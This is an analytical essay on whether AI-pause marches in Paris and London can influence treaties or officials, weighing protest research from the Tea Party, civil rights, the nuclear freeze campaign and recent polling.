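The average Tea Party rally, with 815 people, was similar in size to some of the AI marches. But the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on one day, and the politicians it wanted to pull to the right needed local votes to keep their seats. The Paris marchers wanted a technical agreement from two presidents who don't need French votes.

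The recruitment effect could carry over more easily. For every 100 extra protesters in 2009, there were about nine extra organisers and 79 extra people at rallies the next year. At the same rate, a march of 300 people would give Pause IA about 28 new organisers. The number could be much lower, since many of the marchers probably belonged to the movement already, but even ten would be useful to a volunteer group.

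### How protests get into the news

The political scientist Omar Wasow compared US counties within 100 miles of a Black-led protest in the 1960s with similar counties further away, counting any protest with at least ten participants. In counties that were 90 per cent white, peaceful protests nearby were associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for the Democrats, the party more favourable to civil rights. Protests in which protesters used violence were associated with a loss of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

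Wasow also used rainfall to study the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that they lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in nearby counties that were mostly white. The result for peaceful protests is less certain because it doesn't rest on chance variation like rainfall. *Do protests work?*, a review of natural experiments on protest, points out that peaceful protests may have happened in places that were already moving towards the Democrats.

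Wasow thinks the protests worked through the press. Civil rights organisers often marched in the morning so that television crews could fly their film to New York for the evening news. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

Wasow counted gatherings of as few as ten people as protests, but those people belonged to a mass movement that the whole country was following. The Paris organisers had to create interest from nothing. Their route between the embassies gave Boero a good story a week beforehand. They had chosen the Saturday to suit the summit, but that day they had to compete for French news coverage with a march of 24,000 people over living costs and with scores of arrests.

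A small protest can get coverage if it is part of a larger action. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported on about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office on 20 October. They were taking part in a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August. An organiser from Stop The AI Race spoke at the OpenAI protest.

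### Most recent protests changed few minds

In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, the climate and immigration. They compared opinion before and after each wave began, and compared counties that had more protests with those that had fewer. One of their surveys covered about 1,000 adults every day for a year and a half.

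The protests prompted a lot of online activity but had little effect on almost everything else. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, which raised support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on race. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), shows that online interest usually returned to normal within two weeks. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because the first Women's March drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on opinion.

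All 14 waves reached at least 220 counties, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to change public opinion with one march in one city. However, comparing counties can't detect an effect that television spreads evenly across the country, and surveys taken within months miss slow changes. Rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, still predicted Americans' views on the environment in surveys from 1977 to 1993, mainly among people who had been under 20 at the time.

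*Do protests work?* is more positive. It combines the results on the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day, and finds that good weather on the day moved the vote, or the nearest available measure, by about 1.6 percentage points. Because researchers may not have published studies that found no effect, the reviewer added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, which halved the result to 0.8 points.

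The reviewer is 90 per cent confident that protests work in some circumstances, but unsure about small protests or protests outside the United States. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI US and openly hoped to find that protests work. Even so, the review leaves out a well-known study of Black Lives Matter, which found a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points for the Democrats, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. The study was excluded because rain in the weeks before the protests also seemed to predict the election result, which it shouldn't have done.

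### The 3.5 per cent finding

Many kinds of campaigners cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that a government is likely to fall once 3.5 per cent of the population joins a nonviolent campaign against it. In France, which has about 69 million people, that would be about 2.4 million. The interior ministry counted 600,000 people across the country on 17 October, the day the street unrest began, or 0.9 per cent of the population.

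Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth drew the 3.5 per cent figure from this data in 2013. The figure describes past campaigns and is not a law. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain, where a larger share of the population protested in 2011 and the monarchy survived. Many campaigns succeeded with far fewer people.

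The finding doesn't set a threshold for an AI treaty. A government falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying it, which is more likely when many of them have relatives in the crowd. But a treaty requires those officials to keep working for years to negotiate it, get it approved and inspect the other side. A crowd of 2.4 million might bring down a French government without getting Trump or Xi to sign a treaty. The equivalent crowds would be about 12 million people in the United States and 49 million in China, which does not allow protests of that kind.

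A treaty may also not require mass marches. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no mass marches had demanded it. They had strong scientific evidence, and industry could develop substitutes. Supporters of an AI treaty have weaker evidence, and industry is less able to develop substitutes for AI.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest historical case is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Like the Paris marchers, she asked two rivals to stop together. Her proposal was simple enough for people who knew nothing about missiles to support.

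| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Ronald Reagan proposes that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles |
| June 1982 | Up to a million people march in New York during a UN session on disarmament |
| November 1982 | Voters in eight of nine states back a freeze |
| May 1983 | The House of Representatives passes a freeze resolution |
| November 1983 | New American missiles arrive in Europe, and the Soviet Union leaves the talks |
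| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election against a supporter of the freeze |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

The campaign never got its freeze. The 1987 treaty went further than a freeze by abolishing one class of missile, but it left both countries free to keep building other nuclear weapons. It also took the form Reagan had proposed seven months before the New York march, so the march can't have produced the proposal, although huge protests in Western Europe in the autumn of 1981 may have.

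Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaign against the bomb, thinks protest forced Reagan to soften his language and take arms control seriously. He points out that in April 1982, as the campaign was growing, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who needed to cut military spending and dropped Soviet conditions that had blocked a deal. John Lewis Gaddis stresses that Reagan himself hated nuclear weapons. Some conservatives credit the American arms build-up, which the marchers opposed.

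These explanations are partly compatible. Gorbachev's arrival probably best explains the timing, since the talks had collapsed after the largest protests and succeeded only after he took power. But the movement may have made a deal easier for Reagan to sell at home, and its pressure on Congress kept the issue on the agenda until there was a Soviet leader willing to negotiate. An AI movement could build support for a treaty in the same way, though it might have to wait years for leaders willing to sign one.

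Scientists also contributed without crowds. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that the Soviet government would accept American monitors on its soil. A privately organized demonstration that American and Chinese engineers can check each other's chips might do more for an AI treaty than another march.

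The difference in scale is very large. A million people was about 0.4 per cent of the American population in 1982, and the same share of France today would be roughly 300,000. The freeze campaigners also had local groups, churches and ballot measures across the country, and most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

### What the public already thinks

The marchers may not need to change many minds. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. This strong support for rules doesn't amount to support for a halt, and the question also included data security, which almost everyone favours.

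The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, asked about something closer to the marchers' demand. In its survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The first position is easy to accept, since few people would say they want to build something before it is safe, and Amodei could probably agree with it too. Neither survey included a question about whether people would accept slower medical progress or a treaty with Chinese inspectors. Both also came before the Hugging Face attack, which may have increased support for restrictions.

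The European evidence is less direct. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people across the European Union, 84 per cent thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This fits the concerns of the Hiatus coalition better than those of Pause IA, and is little evidence of whether the French would want to stop the race.

If most people already lean towards caution, the movement's main problem is that few of them vote or campaign on it. Marches could therefore help by making the issue more important to these people, even if they persuade nobody. The evidence from recent American protests is not encouraging here either, because the attention they raised usually faded quickly.

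### Pressure on officials and help for insiders

Legislators seem to respond to protests close to home. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study of the school climate strikes in Germany. Legislators whose districts had more protests posted more about the climate and engaged with it more in parliamentary debates. Repeated protests increased the effect. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in such findings. Talking about a subject is also easier than passing a law. Still, the study suggests that Pause IA could influence French deputies more with several small protests in their districts than with one march between embassies.

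PauseAI US combines protest with lobbying. In 2026, it brought volunteers to Washington, taught them how to talk to politicians and arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 of them. The volunteers also demonstrated at the Capitol, where few outsiders paid attention. The meetings could matter more than the demonstration, but the demonstration helped strangers become a group that might come back.

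Marches can also help AI company employees who already want to slow down, because they can point to the crowd outside as evidence that the public cares. But the employees who signed July's open letter mostly had their own reasons, including what they had seen at work, and no one has shown that the marches influenced them. Over a thousand signatures from AI company employees probably also impressed politicians more than a few hundred marchers did.

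A more radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Grist describes a British study of the climate group Just Stop Oil, which blocked a major road around London in November 2022. Two weeks later, public support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth had risen. Similarly, the marchers' demand for a full stop may make Amodei's waiting periods look like a sensible compromise. That would help to slow AI but could leave the marchers further from their treaty.

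### Did protests draw the Davos remarks?

Stop The AI Race mentions that Hassabis said he was open to a conditional pause in January 2026 and adds, "That was the main ask of our Google DeepMind protest in September 2025." The campaign clearly implies a connection but doesn't directly claim to have caused the remark.

The order of events is consistent with the protest having influenced Hassabis, and the protesters had asked him almost exactly this question. A hunger strike outside the office is also hard for a company's staff to miss. But Hassabis was worried about AI long before the strike. In May 2023, he, Altman and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone with that view could easily have said he was open to a pause if everyone else stopped, even without any protest. An account from Hassabis or his colleagues would be much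 better evidence of the strike's influence than the fact that he spoke four months after it.

The campaign can more plausibly make the smaller claim that it helped spread a question executives find it awkward not to answer. But by September 2026, executives were also influencing the campaign. Trazzi took its demand to City Hall after Amodei and Altman had called for government action.

The same caution applies to London. About a thousand people marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and nine days later Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI. Governments usually prepare such announcements for longer than nine days, and the parliamentary committee was already pressing for a law in September. The march probably did not give Burnham the idea, though it may have confirmed to him that the subject was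 worth raising.

### Whether a small turnout does harm

A poorly attended march could hurt the cause by showing officials that few people care enough to come. Similarly, in a well-known theory by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, leaders learn how strongly the public feels from the size of a protest. The Paris organisers increased the potential harm by telling supporters how important a large turnout was, and they could not attribute a small one to rain.

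A small crowd is weaker evidence of low support when other things could have kept people away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks strong and weak support for the cause are equally likely. On a normal Saturday, a strongly supported cause would have a 20 per cent chance of drawing only a few hundred people, and a weakly supported one an 80 per cent chance. After seeing a few hundred, the official should lower the chance of strong support from 50 to 20 per cent. If rival protests and fear of unrest raise the chances of such a small crowd to 60 and 90 per cent, the official should lower it only to 40 per cent. Officials also have polls, which measure support much better than a crowd does.

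The Tea Party study gives some more reason to doubt that the signal matters most. Rain had nothing to do with what people in a county believed, yet the smaller rallies it caused still led to weaker results, and the effect on members of Congress didn't fade as members got better information. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly because people met there and then organised together. So a small march probably has less effect mainly because it recruits fewer organisers.

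In Paris, the lack of coverage limited the damage as well as the benefits, since officials who never heard of the march couldn't judge the movement by the size of its crowd. Backlash is also unlikely, because Gethin and Pons found that protests generally don't cause it unless they turn violent. The greater danger is that volunteers get discouraged and stop coming. London's experience is more encouraging for them, since the November crowd there was about three times the size of February's.
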